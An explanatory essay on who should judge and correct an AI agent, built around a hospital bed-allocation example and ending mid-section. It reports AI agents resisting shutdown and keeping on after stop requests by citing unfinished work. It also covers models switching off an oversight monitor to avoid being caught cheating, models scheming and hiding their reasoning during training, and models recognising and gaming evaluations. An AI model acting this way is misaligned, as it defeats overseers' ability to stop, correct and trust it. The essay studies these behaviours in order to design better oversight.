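# Who should judge and correct an AI agent: its designer, the agent itself or an independent overseer?

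## What is it to correct an AI agent, and who could judge that it needs correcting?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues aims by taking in information, choosing among possible actions and carrying them out without a person approving each step. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) roughly defines an agent as something that does whatever it believes will best achieve its goals. The agent's designer is the person or organisation that sets those goals and builds or trains the system. Designers make mistakes, and training does not always produce what they intended, so an agent will sometimes need correction. Correcting an agent means stopping it, retraining it or changing its aims because somebody has judged it to be flawed.

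Much of the technical research on correction concerns whether the agent will allow it. Less attention has gone to the prior question of who decides that the agent is flawed and what the repair should be.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent allocate its beds. The designer told it to maximise the years of life saved, so a patient who would gain forty years from treatment comes before one who would gain ten. Staff complain about some of its decisions. Before anyone changes the agent, someone has to decide whether those decisions were faulty or were hard choices that it made well.

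### The definition of 2015

A correctable AI agent is called "corrigible". In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) apply the word to any system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". They give four criteria. A corrigible agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent tends to repair it, or at least reports the breakage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other agents, which must also be corrigible.

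This wording makes the creators the judges, because whether an intervention counts as corrective depends on what they think of it. Elsewhere, the paper also describes the faults to be corrected as "what the programmers see as mistakes". Relying on the creators' judgment has odd results. A corrigible hospital agent would cooperate with its designer even if she made it worse while honestly believing she was repairing it. The definition also places no requirement on the agent when a ward doctor finds a real fault and tries to fix it against the designer's wishes.

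Soares and colleagues were asking a different question, which was whether anyone could build a powerful agent with no incentive to resist correction. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the programmers are right. They didn't assume that programmers are infallible. In their formal model, they treat the programmers' first attempt at writing down their own goals as "potentially flawed, and therefore untrusted", though the programmers are still the ones who distrust it.

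### Why an agent might resist

We can expect an agent to resist a change to its aim if the change would hinder that aim. Suppose the hospital agent, which ranks futures only by years of life saved, has information that its designer plans to replace this aim with another rule. It will presumably save fewer years of life under the new rule, so it will rank blocking the change above allowing it, as long as blocking it loses few years of life. This argument doesn't assume that the agent fears death, and it holds even if the agent has an accurate picture of what its designer intended.

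Soares and colleagues worked through a simple version, in which the agent has a shutdown button and receives one score for its normal work and another for shutting down when someone presses the button. In an example with invented figures, the hospital agent expects to save 1,000 years of life if it keeps running, and there is an even chance that staff will press the button. The agent can cut that chance to one in ten by dissuading them, but the effort would reduce the years of life it saves by 10. If shutting down scores 0, the agent can expect to score 500 by leaving the staff alone and 891 (nine-tenths of 990) by interfering. If shutting down scores 2,000, the agent does better by provoking them into pressing the button. It gains nothing from either kind of interference when shutting down scores the same as carrying on, which is 1,000 here.

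A correcting term can hold the two scores equal as circumstances change, but the proposal then fails in two other ways. The agent will not give up a single year of life to make sure that software it writes for, say, the ambulances also obeys the stop command. It also gains by arranging for someone to press the button whenever the news is bad, because its calculations assume that nobody will press the button, and on that assumption the news must have been good. Soares and colleagues were also dissatisfied with the idea of making the agent unsure of its own goal, which was later used in a model called the off-switch game. They imagined an agent whose goal is the inner satisfaction of all humans. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

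Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes getting an agent to accept changes to its goal by scoring each action as if the agent had refused every change, then adding a small bonus for accepting them. He tested the idea by giving it as a written instruction to three language models, which could switch off a monitor that would otherwise shut them down for cheating on coding tasks. They switched it off in 73% of cases without the instruction and in 1% with it.

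Philosophers disagree about how widely the argument for resistance applies. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that staying in operation may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with others, such as respect for what people prefer. The argument therefore needs premises about which goals an agent has and how it weighs them. It applies to the hospital agent because that agent has a single goal. Present-day systems mostly stop when told to, but not always. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop requests into records of programming work and gave these to seven current models. Between 0.8% and 3.6% of the responses, depending on the setting, did not comply. Some agents carried on even after verifying that the request was genuine, citing unfinished work.

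### Execution flaws and value flaws

Suppose, then, that the hospital agent does cooperate. What is there to correct? Staff complain of two things. The agent sometimes misreads ages: it takes a woman of 38 for a woman of 83, and she loses her bed to someone with less to gain. It also always ranks disabled patients last, because on the hospital's figures they have fewer years ahead of them. (Assume that the figures are accurate. If they were wrong, this would be another sort of misreading.)

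The misread ages are an execution flaw, a way in which the agent departs from what its designer intended. With the ranking, the designer asked for years of life and the agent delivers them, so any fault lies in the intention itself and is a value flaw. Whether there is one is open to argument, and checking the records won't settle it. A defender of the rule can say that scarce beds should go where they do the most good, and that any other rule throws away years that somebody could have lived. A critic will reply that a disabled woman has as strong a claim to treatment as anyone else, and that a rule which never puts her first treats her life as worth less.

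The technical literature is more useful on execution flaws. Hudson lists three main reasons for changing an agent's goal: someone made a mistake in specifying it, the agent learned it badly, or the desired goal has changed. The first two are execution flaws. For example, a company might reward its model for users' approval and unintentionally train it to flatter them. The third is closer to a value flaw, but it covers only cases where the designer has changed her mind, not those where she is wrong and still content with her instruction.

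Plenty of people could catch the misread ages. A nurse could notice that the screen lists a young patient as old. The designer could compare the agent's decisions with what she meant it to do, and the agent could check each age against a date of birth. All of them would be judging by the patient's true age. With the ranking, what people notice depends on what they are looking for. The designer goes through the logs and finds the years of life adding up as they should. The agent scores its decisions by the same aim, so it finds no error. A disabled patient's daughter may see the pattern within a week. She may also be mistaken, since it is hard to tell a policy from bad luck when she sees only one patient's care and has no access to the calculation.

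### Noticing, ruling and carrying out

Correcting an agent involves three powers that are often treated as one: noticing that something may be wrong, deciding whether it is a flaw and what would fix it, and making the change. In a small software project, one programmer may hold all three, so the distinction hardly matters. But in the hospital, different people hold them. The daughter notices the ranking, an ethics committee decides that it is unjust, and only the designer's engineers can change the agent. If the complaint had gone only to the engineers, they might have answered, correctly, that the agent was working as intended.

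Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, draw a similar division in a formal treatment of shutdown. Their example is a chatbot whose training rewards it for the time a person spends talking to it. It can escape her control by influencing her so that she never asks it to stop, or by opening a new chat window after she has asked. To address the first danger, the human must be *vigilant*, which means she requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, letting the agent go on has a lower expected value than stopping it. To address the second, the agent must be *obedient*, which means it shuts down with certainty when she requests it. Carey and Everitt add that shutting the agent down must do no harm on balance, since otherwise an agent could avoid correction by making itself indispensable. A hospital that has dismissed its bed managers may be in that position, with a ruling against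 the agent that it cannot carry out without doing more harm than good.

Obedience concerns carrying out the correction. Vigilance covers both noticing a problem and ruling on it, and Carey and Everitt measure it by the human's own utility, meaning how good or bad outcomes are for her. An overseer (whoever examines an agent's conduct and can approve, stop or correct it) who values only years of life could therefore be perfectly vigilant over the hospital agent and never object to the ranking.

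### The candidates

Later writers have used broader terms than "creators", which could allow someone other than the agent's builders to judge it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes correction "by authorised humans", while Nayebi (2026) refers to correcting a system "if it goes astray", which leaves open who decides that it has.

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) gives the power to correct an agent to "authorized parties", who in its running example are the public. An agent manages a car factory and earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. People gradually discover the drawbacks of petrol cars and decide to end their production by pressing a button that turns the 2 points into a loss of 2. Holtman suggests reading the button as a new law. If the uncorrected agent has any ability to lobby, it diverts part of its production into postponing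 the decision. Until then it has built exactly what its designer rewarded it for building, so the public is correcting something very like a value flaw, and the designer has no say in the decision.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) prefers "principal", a party whose instructions the agent follows by design. In one of its examples, an agent considers telling the principal its thoughts in case they are flawed. Such an agent would help to notice errors but leave the judgement to someone else. However, an agent may have several principals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user, whose interests may conflict, and treats the choice among them as partly a matter of governance. Having the agent defer to everyone would not solve the problem. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking who had sent a request, one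 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stopped for 26 of 32 shutdown requests that the researchers had planted in the data it was reading. Hudson, whose own method would make agents easier to correct, warns that whoever controls the correction channel could turn an agent from broadly beneficial aims to narrow private ones. Whom an agent should obey is a separate dispute, but it presupposes some view about whose judgement should count.

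The hospital's three candidates are an independent overseer, the agent itself and its designer. An independent overseer did not design the agent, does not depend on the designer and does not share her errors. Each of these is a matter of degree. For example, an ethics committee may have had no hand in the design and still answer to the manager who bought the system. The agent can review every admission it has ever decided, which no committee will do. Soares and colleagues wrote that ideally they would want "a system that somehow understands that it may be flawed", though they added that nobody was close to formalising such a thing. The designer knows first-hand what she meant the agent to do, and without that knowledge it is hard to tell whether a strange decision is a malfunction or what she intended.

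## Why might the designer be the only one able to judge an agent's flaws?

The hospital's designer knows what she meant when she told the agent to maximise the years of life saved. Someone who wanted to make her its only judge could start from that knowledge and argue like this:

1. A flaw in an agent is a departure from what its designer intended.
2. Only the designer knows what she intended.
3. Only the designer can see the data that trained the agent, its internal workings and the logs of what it has done.
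4. Only the designer has the skill to make sense of them.

Therefore only she can judge whether the agent is flawed.

There are two arguments that only the designer can judge an agent's flaws. The first is that if a flaw is a departure from an intention that only the designer knows, outsiders could not recognise one even with access to every log. The second is that outsiders could not see or understand the agent's workings, so they could not tell whether it was doing what the designer intended, even if they knew exactly what that was. Either argument would rule outsiders out if it succeeded, so a critic has to answer both.

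### What the designer meant

Defining a flaw as a departure from the designer's intention has the advantage of giving questions about flaws a factual answer. The designer meant the agent to use each patient's true age, but it sometimes uses another, and we can call that a flaw without settling any ethical question. Words like "unjust" have no such factual basis. Two ethics committees could study the agent's ranking of disabled patients and reach opposite verdicts, and next year's members could reverse them both.

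The definition gets this clarity by leaving out value flaws. The agent ranks disabled patients last because the designer's instruction has that result, so by definition nothing is wrong with the agent, which leaves the critic's complaint unanswered and impossible to state. If an accident in training had led the agent to give disabled patients the same priority as everyone else, that would be the flaw, and correcting it would mean ranking them last. The designer could also fix the misread ages without changing the agent, by announcing that she now intends it to use whatever age it reads.

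A defender might widen "intended" to cover what the designer would want if she thought harder. The ranking could then count as a flaw, since she presumably wants to be fair to disabled patients. But she would lose her special position as judge. She knows what she had in mind when she wrote the instruction, but she can only predict what she would conclude after a month of listening to disabled patients and their doctors. A colleague who has already listened to them may predict it better.

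Only the designer knows her intention until she shares it. AI companies now publish specifications, documents describing how they mean their models to behave, and anyone can compare a model's conduct with them. If the hospital's designer writes down that the agent should calculate age from the date of birth, a nurse can catch it doing something else. Writing the intention down in advance also guards against the designer changing her account of it afterwards. If her word is the only evidence, she can look at an embarrassing decision and say that she meant it.

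Suppose the specification doesn't say whether the agent should hold a bed empty overnight in case of an emergency while a patient waits in a corridor. Asking the designer will help if she thought about such cases. Often she won't have, and her answer will then be a new decision about what the agent should do. Her memory of the design gives her no special authority to make that decision. When the designer is a company, the people who wrote the specification, chose the training data and set the rewards may have had different intentions.

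A company may also publish one intention and train for another. To detect that, outsiders need a record of what it did during training. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety risks, proposes such a record in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) and calls it a process review. Whenever the developer changed course during a training run, it would log what it had observed and how it responded, and share the log with an outside evaluator. The log would show which kinds of misbehaviour the developer tried to remove and which it let pass, and that is better evidence of its intentions than a general statement of principles.

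### What outsiders could see

So the dispute is now about the records and the agent's workings, which the designer can see and outsiders usually can't. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard terms for the several kinds of access an auditor might have. The table applies them to the misread ages, with invented details.

| Kind of access | What auditors can examine | What it might add about the misread ages |
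|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The agent's outputs for inputs of their own choosing | Some invented patients get the wrong priority |
| Internals ("white-box") | The numbers that training has set (weights), the values the network computes as it works (activations), and its behaviour after further training | Which part of the network handles ages, and which inputs confuse it |
| Development records ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, documentation, details of deployment, the developer's own test results | One clinic's forms had their digits reversed |
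| Staff | Explanations and technical help from the people who built it | An engineer remembers changing the date format in March |

Casper and colleagues treat help from staff as a form of outside-the-box access. They also describe "grey-box" access, where auditors see only some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output.

Querying an agent can reveal a flaw even to someone who does not know how the agent works. The disabled patient's daughter saw only one case, so she could not tell whether it reflected a policy or bad luck. If she could query the agent, she could invent a few hundred pairs of patients who are alike except that one has a disability that shortens life, and see which patient in each pair gets the bed. The results would show her how the agent ranks them.

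*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because queries give evidence about the actual system, work regardless of its internal structure, are easy to repeat, and carry less risk than deeper access. Its claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice now looks too strong. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators say they worry about models recognising a test and changing their behaviour to pass it.

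Queries are also poor at finding rare failures. An AI system can receive a vast number of inputs, so auditors must guess which ones matter. If the hospital agent reverses digits only on one ambulance service's form, auditors could run thousands of invented patients without ever using that form. Casper and colleagues point out that queries can prove that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can guarantee that none does. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

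Some developers have nevertheless argued that outsiders can judge a system without seeing its internals. Google, lobbying over the draft EU AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It also fits badly with the case for the designer as sole judge, because seeing the internals gives the designer little advantage if queries tell outsiders all they need. If queries don't tell them enough, that would be a reason to show them more.

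Auditors with access to a system's internals can search for failures systematically. They can calculate how small changes to an input would shift the output, then adjust the input step by step towards one that makes the system fail. In language models, this method often finds strings of text that look like gibberish and that a human tester would be unlikely to try. Auditors can also train the model a little further to see whether abilities the developer tried to remove come back.

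A model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine auditors who suspect a chatbot of pandering to its users' politics. If the auditors can only query the model, they have to collect conversations and look for pandering. Access to the internals also lets them test whether a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) can tell from the model's internal state whether a user has presented herself as conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to her politics.

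Development records mostly help auditors decide where to look. If an unrepresentative group produced the training data, auditors know which social biases to test for. If they can read the company's test results, they can spend their time on whatever the company didn't test. Auditors may also find things in the records that the owners missed. Researchers who audited widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

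### Why outsiders don't see it already

A designer could show all of this information to other people. Her reasons for withholding it usually concern secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. These are good reasons to be careful about who sees it, but they don't suggest that an outsider who saw it would be unable to judge the agent's flaws. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and that of evaluators, and has begun giving one outside team access similar to an employee's.

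Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors access to a model while protecting the developer's secrets. The developer can run the auditors' analyses on its own servers and return the results, so that nobody copies the weights. It can also give auditors a mock model and mock data for developing their tests, then run the finished tests on the real ones. Auditors can also work on the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities, and sign confidentiality agreements like those that bind financial auditors. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors of passing know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly try to recruit one another's researchers.

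The safeguards protect training data better than ideas for algorithms. Apollo Research notes that training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can protect it by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves them. An idea for an algorithm may fit into a sentence or two, and evaluators can't unlearn it, so the developer has to rely on a non-disclosure agreement. Some of what the designer sees will therefore remain risky to share, particularly with people who also work with her competitors.

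### Can the designer read her own agent?

The argument also depends on the designer understanding what she sees. Someone who writes ordinary software can usually explain what each line is for. The designer of a trained network, however, chooses the data and how to score the outputs, and training then adjusts an enormous number of weights until the scores improve. She could print out every weight in the hospital agent and still have no idea why a woman of 38 lost her bed. Asking the agent may not help either, because the reasons language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

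Researchers have tools for interpreting networks, but in 2024 Casper and colleagues called them imperfect. They said that thorough analysis had succeeded on simple tasks but was hard to scale up. Researchers have also yet to agree on how to measure the risk that AI systems will try to escape human control as they grow more powerful, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies test whether their models behave as intended and report the results, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests.

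Both AI companies and outside evaluators told NPR that the science of evaluation is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models had become so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR examined confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports significant uncertainty among Anthropic's researchers as well as its own. The assessment concerned the pace of research rather than a flaw in an agent, but neither insiders nor outsiders could interpret the same evidence with confidence.

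The designer may still have an advantage in skill. Apollo Research, which has an incentive to play that advantage down, concedes that developers have "substantially more context and expertise" for investigating their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly build up. Some of this expertise is practical. Casper and colleagues observe that even training a model a little further as part of an audit can require settings that took the developer weeks or months to find. They add that auditors who receive the developer's code don't have to repeat that work, so the developer can share at least this part of its expertise.

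Apollo Research also argues that finding hidden goals in a model takes different skills from building one. A single developer has little commercial reason to develop those skills, but an outside group that examined several companies' models could do so and spread the cost. Such groups are currently small, and NPR cites an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a consultancy that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies during their careers. That may compromise their independence, but it also means that employees can take their skills with them when they leave a company.

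The designer alone has the skill to judge an agent's flaws partly because no one else has access to its training. Apollo Research describes a chicken-and-egg problem: evaluators can't learn to assess training runs without seeing some, but developers have little reason to show them to people who lack that skill. As a small first step, it suggests that a developer could pick two saved copies of a model that come from nearby points in training but behave very differently, and share only the data from between those points. Alternatively, the two sides could practise on an old training run whose secrets no longer matter much.

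### Being there during training

The strongest evidence for the designer's advantage may come from the agent's training history. Apollo Research focuses mainly on scheming, which it defines as an AI covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities from them. It argues that a scheming model would escape detection only if it chose well when to misbehave, avoiding anything flagrant while its developers had effective oversight, and its reasoning was too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other circumstances.

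A finished model might meet both conditions even though an earlier version did not. Halfway through training, it might reason openly about gaming the process, then learn not to show this reasoning by the end. The designer could have seen this happen, but people who tested only the finished model would find nothing. Apollo Research is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training, but considers it likely enough to justify looking for it then.

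Its answer is to let outsiders examine the training as well. At the lightest level, they test saved copies of the model from different stages of training. They can send their tests to the developer or, better, question the copies directly and adapt as they go. This could show that a model once reasoned about gaming its training, but not whether training rewarded it for doing so. To find that out, evaluators would have to inspect the training data and the model's attempts at its training tasks. They could then also tell whether a flaw came from one faulty dataset, which is fairly easy to fix, or from a general pressure spread across hundreds of tasks. Apollo Research worries that a company's own staff will feel pushed to settle for the easy diagnosis.

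The process reviews described earlier address a problem that neither kind of inspection would reveal. Suppose a developer notices alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and trains it on examples of more pleasant reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but if done often enough, it becomes hard to distinguish from teaching the model to hide what it is reasoning about. An outsider who saw only the final, pleasant reasoning would draw the wrong conclusion, and so might a new member of the developer's own team.

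Even the designer may not know how to test an agent for scheming correctly. Apollo Research admits that it is unclear how to do so, "even with perfect access", because nobody has yet observed a model that clearly schemes in this sense.

### The access that outside assessors now ask for

Outside assessors used to have far less access. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits, partly because it "didn't have the access necessary to perform a proper evaluation". By September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* was calling for access equivalent to an employee's. One reason is that a model can do serious harm while a company is using it internally, long before there is a finished version to test. The paper cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents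 as an incident that tests of a final model could not have caught. Another reason is that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs.

METR has reached a similar position. According to its *Updates*, in July 2026 METR set out the questions outsiders should answer when an agent has acted against human intent, and the access they might need to answer them. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR's approach involves examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

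In October it followed this with a proposal for alignment assessments, which examine whether a developer's agents do what people intend. According to Mother Jones, the proposal outlines a method for understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. METR wrote that independent experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the training code and the company's simulation tools. Assessors now ask for this level of access as standard, which is far more than the queries most of them once had to rely on.

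The comparison with an employee also suggests a reply to the original argument. A new engineer at an AI company did not design its existing models. She learns what her colleagues intended from documents, code and conversation, and in time the company relies on her to say when something has gone wrong. A capable outsider with the same access and enough time should be able to learn most of this too. The designer would still save months of catching up and may remember things that nobody wrote down.

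Apollo Research thinks developers' head start is largest on problems they already have reason to solve, such as a model that cheats on its training tasks so badly that it stops learning anything useful. Outsiders are most useful where the developer has less incentive to look. If the hospital agent were leaving beds empty because it misread ages, its designer might lose her contract, and she would probably find the fault faster than anyone. She has less reason to look for a misreading that affects only a few patients who never complain. Outsiders could look for it if they had her logs and training data.

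The same access would help them much less in judging the ranking of disabled patients. They could trace how the agent came to put those patients last and confirm that it was following the designer's instruction. But they would still have to decide whether the instruction was unjust, and the designer's knowledge of how the agent works is no advantage in deciding that.

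## How can the values a designer built in bias her judgement?

The designer of the hospital agent may be less able than other people to judge whether her instruction was unjust, because she thought it was fair. When she reviews the agent's decisions, she will probably judge them by the belief behind that instruction.

### How the circle works

Her work goes roughly like this:

1. She believes that a bed should go to whoever would gain the most years of life from it.
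2. She trains the agent to allocate beds that way.
3. To check the training, she takes a sample of its decisions and works out who would have gained the most years in each case.
4. Where the agent chose somebody else, she counts an error and retrains it. Where it chose the same patient, she counts a success.

The check in step 3 uses the belief from step 1 as its standard, and nothing in between calls that belief into question.

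Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent makes 1,000 decisions a month. In 20 of them it misreads an age and gives the bed to the wrong patient by the designer's own rule. In another 60, a disabled patient loses a bed because she has fewer years left to live. The designer checks all 1,000, finds the 20 and concludes that the agent is right 98% of the time. She retrains it, the 20 errors fall to 2, and her next check gives 99.8%. If the critics of the ranking are right, the other 60 decisions are also faulty, so the true share of faulty decisions has only fallen from 8% to 6.2%, and the designer counts 60 of the remaining 62 as successes. More training could raise her score to 100% without removing any of those 60. It might even add a few, because an agent that misreads ages will sometimes mistake a disabled patient for a much younger woman and give her the bed, and an agent that reads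 ages correctly would not.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish the correct goal for an AI system from the goal its creators intend and the goal they actually specify. The designer can catch a mismatch between what she intended and what she specified, or between what she specified and what the agent learned. But a value flaw is a difference between the correct goal and the intended one, and she has no separate record of the correct goal to compare with the one she intended.

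Her check is self-referential evaluation, which means judging an agent by standards that come from the agent itself or from the process that made it. The 60 decisions are a shared blind spot, which means faulty actions that both the agent and its judge believe are right, for the same reason.

The designer can still notice faults in the values she built in, because she has more values than she wrote down. If she met a disabled patient whom the agent had sent home three times, she might feel that something had gone wrong, even though every calculation was correct. Her check is circular only to the extent that it relies on the values she built in. In a large system it usually will rely on them, because nobody can meet all the patients, and a program that scores thousands of decisions needs a written rule.

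### Three biases and their remedies

Three biases could keep the designer from finding a flaw: the standard she shares with the agent, her choice of tests and her motive. They can occur together, but they need different remedies, as we can see by removing them from the hospital example one at a time.

The designer's contract depends on a good report, so she has a motive to find no flaws. If the hospital paid her for each flaw she found, she would search harder, but she might search in the wrong places. She built the agent with the hospital's own admission forms, so she tests it on those and never tries the ambulance service's form, on which the agent reverses the digits of people's ages. The hospital can deal with this by asking a nurse to pick the cases. The nurse includes some ambulance forms and two dozen disabled patients. The designer finds the reversed digits at once, but she passes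 the agent's decisions on the disabled patients because she thinks they are right. Neither the payment nor the nurse's choice of cases changes the standard she judges by, and to get a different standard she would have to listen to somebody who holds one.

### Do AI models carry their makers' values?

The argument about a shared standard is that a designer's values end up in her system and that she then sees nothing wrong with them there. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim.

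Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 language models from companies in the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They avoided political questionnaires, because a model's answers to those can change with the wording. Instead, they asked each model simply to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in whichever of the six official languages of the United Nations it supported. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. (Using a model to grade its own text has problems of its own.)

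The researchers then compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. These differences could reflect the language as well as the maker. Language cannot explain the differences among American models that all answered in English. Google's model was more favourable to figures associated with equality and sustainability, and xAI's to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

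Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify what caused the differences between the models, because they lacked information about how most of them were made. They also classified the makers by company and country, and did not ask any of them what they believed. The title of their paper therefore goes a little further than their data. The differences might reflect what the designers value, what they think customers or governments want, or what happened to be in the training text. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that the study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

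Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the cause by comparing models before and after post-training, the stage at which a company turns a general predictor of text into an assistant by teaching it which answers are good. They described conflicts between two countries to both versions of seven small models and had each one pick the country that had acted more justifiably. In one conflict, a country shoots down a military plane that has entered its airspace, and the two sides disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. The researchers also swapped the countries' places to cancel out any preference for the country named first.

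Before post-training, Alibaba's model Qwen 2.5 showed no clear preference for or against China. Afterwards it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models shifted in the direction their maker's location would suggest, which meant away from China for the three Western ones. A fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided one time in eight, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. A test that also used the size of the shifts gave a stronger result (p = 0.032). However, only Qwen clearly favoured China after post-training. One of the six, from the Chinese company Zhipu, started from an unusual "base" version that may already have had some post-training.

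Other researchers trace bias to the text a model is trained on. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) attributes models' preferences among countries to the dominant narratives in their training data, and reports that simple attempts to remove the bias had limited effect. A study in *Nature* led by Hannah Waight found that Chinese state-linked media appear in training data and can influence a model's answers. The researchers found similar patterns across 37 countries, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. They conclude that institutions can affect AI systems "that they do not directly regulate" (quoted in Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*).

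The two explanations have different consequences for how well the designer can judge her model. She may well notice a slant that comes from the state media of a country she has never lived in, because she doesn't share it. But if the slant comes from newspapers she grew up reading, she and her model have picked it up from the same source, and her judgement can become circular even if she never chose to build the slant in.

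A third possibility is that the model adapts to the politics of the person using it, which would make the designer's own testing less useful. Agência FAPESP, the news service of a Brazilian research funder, reports on a study that describes language models as "ideological chameleons" that produce personalised echo chambers. A designer testing such a model would hear something close to her own opinions, and might conclude that it is balanced.

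These studies support the first claim reasonably well, at least for some models, but leave the second mostly untested. One test would be to give staff at several AI companies unlabelled answers from all of their models and ask which ones are slanted. If staff tended to pick their own company's model as the neutral one, that would be direct evidence of a shared blind spot. The argument would be much weaker if they could spot their own model's slant as easily as a rival's.

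### Values with a doubtful origin

A designer might accept that her agent has her values but see no problem, because she thinks they are correct. Dale and Saad examine one reason for her to be less sure, based on where values come from.

In a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The discovery removes your justification, because the pill would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, but it doesn't show that the belief is false (one species does grow there). Philosophers who make evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to morality. They claim that natural selection shaped some or all of our values, and that it favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, which need not be what is right. They have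 used these arguments against the desire for retribution, the preference for our own species and, most ambitiously, all moral beliefs.

Suppose an engineer finds such an argument convincing and is about to train an AI system on the values it undermines. Dale and Saad think she should not simply go ahead, because she has lost her grounds for relying on those values. They think this holds even if the argument is mistaken and her values are fine. They also warn that a system may inherit its creators' errors when the creators handle such arguments badly.

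Dale and Saad call the standing of evolutionary debunking "extremely controversial". A debunking argument that discredits every value also leaves the engineer with nothing better to put into the machine. Narrower arguments are more useful because she can still use her other values to correct the doubtful one.

The same question applies to values that don't come from evolution. Perhaps the hospital's designer learned to count years of life on a health economics course, where everybody used them because they are easy to measure. Ease of measurement has no bearing on whether it is fair to put disabled patients last, so she has reason to look for independent support for the rule. Her clean test results can't provide it, because she used the same rule to mark the tests. Similarly, if someone took the baobab pill and then wrote a geography quiz, she would give full marks to every pupil who answered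 "Australia", but those marks wouldn't be evidence of where baobabs grow. A defender of the rule could still argue, for example, that every year of life matters equally, whoever lives it.

### Choosing what to test

A designer's choice of tests can hide execution flaws as well as value flaws. If a programmer forgets while writing her code that some forms put the month before the day, she will probably forget it again when she writes the tests. She isn't trying to deceive anyone, and she could recognise the fault immediately if she saw it.

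A related problem arises when a company can run many tests and choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena was one of the most popular rankings of language models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the answer they found more helpful. The votes gave each model a rating like those used in chess. Having the public vote without knowing whose model they were judging seems like good protection against a biased designer.

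However, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a small group of preferred companies test several models privately and submit only the score of their favourite. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. This inflates scores because they depend partly on luck. If a company enters ten identical models, their scores will differ because they meet different users, questions and opponents, and the company can publish only the highest score. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual chess scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The researchers also entered multiple variants of their own on the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the models were identical or barely different.

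This is imperfect evidence about a designer who tests where she expects success. The companies selected among results, not questions, and presumably knew it, which suggests a motive as much as a mistake. But it shows that impartial judges aren't enough if the designer controls which of their verdicts anyone sees. Publishing every test result would remove that control. It wouldn't help with tests that nobody thought to run, so somebody other than the designer also has to choose some of the cases.

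### Having something to gain

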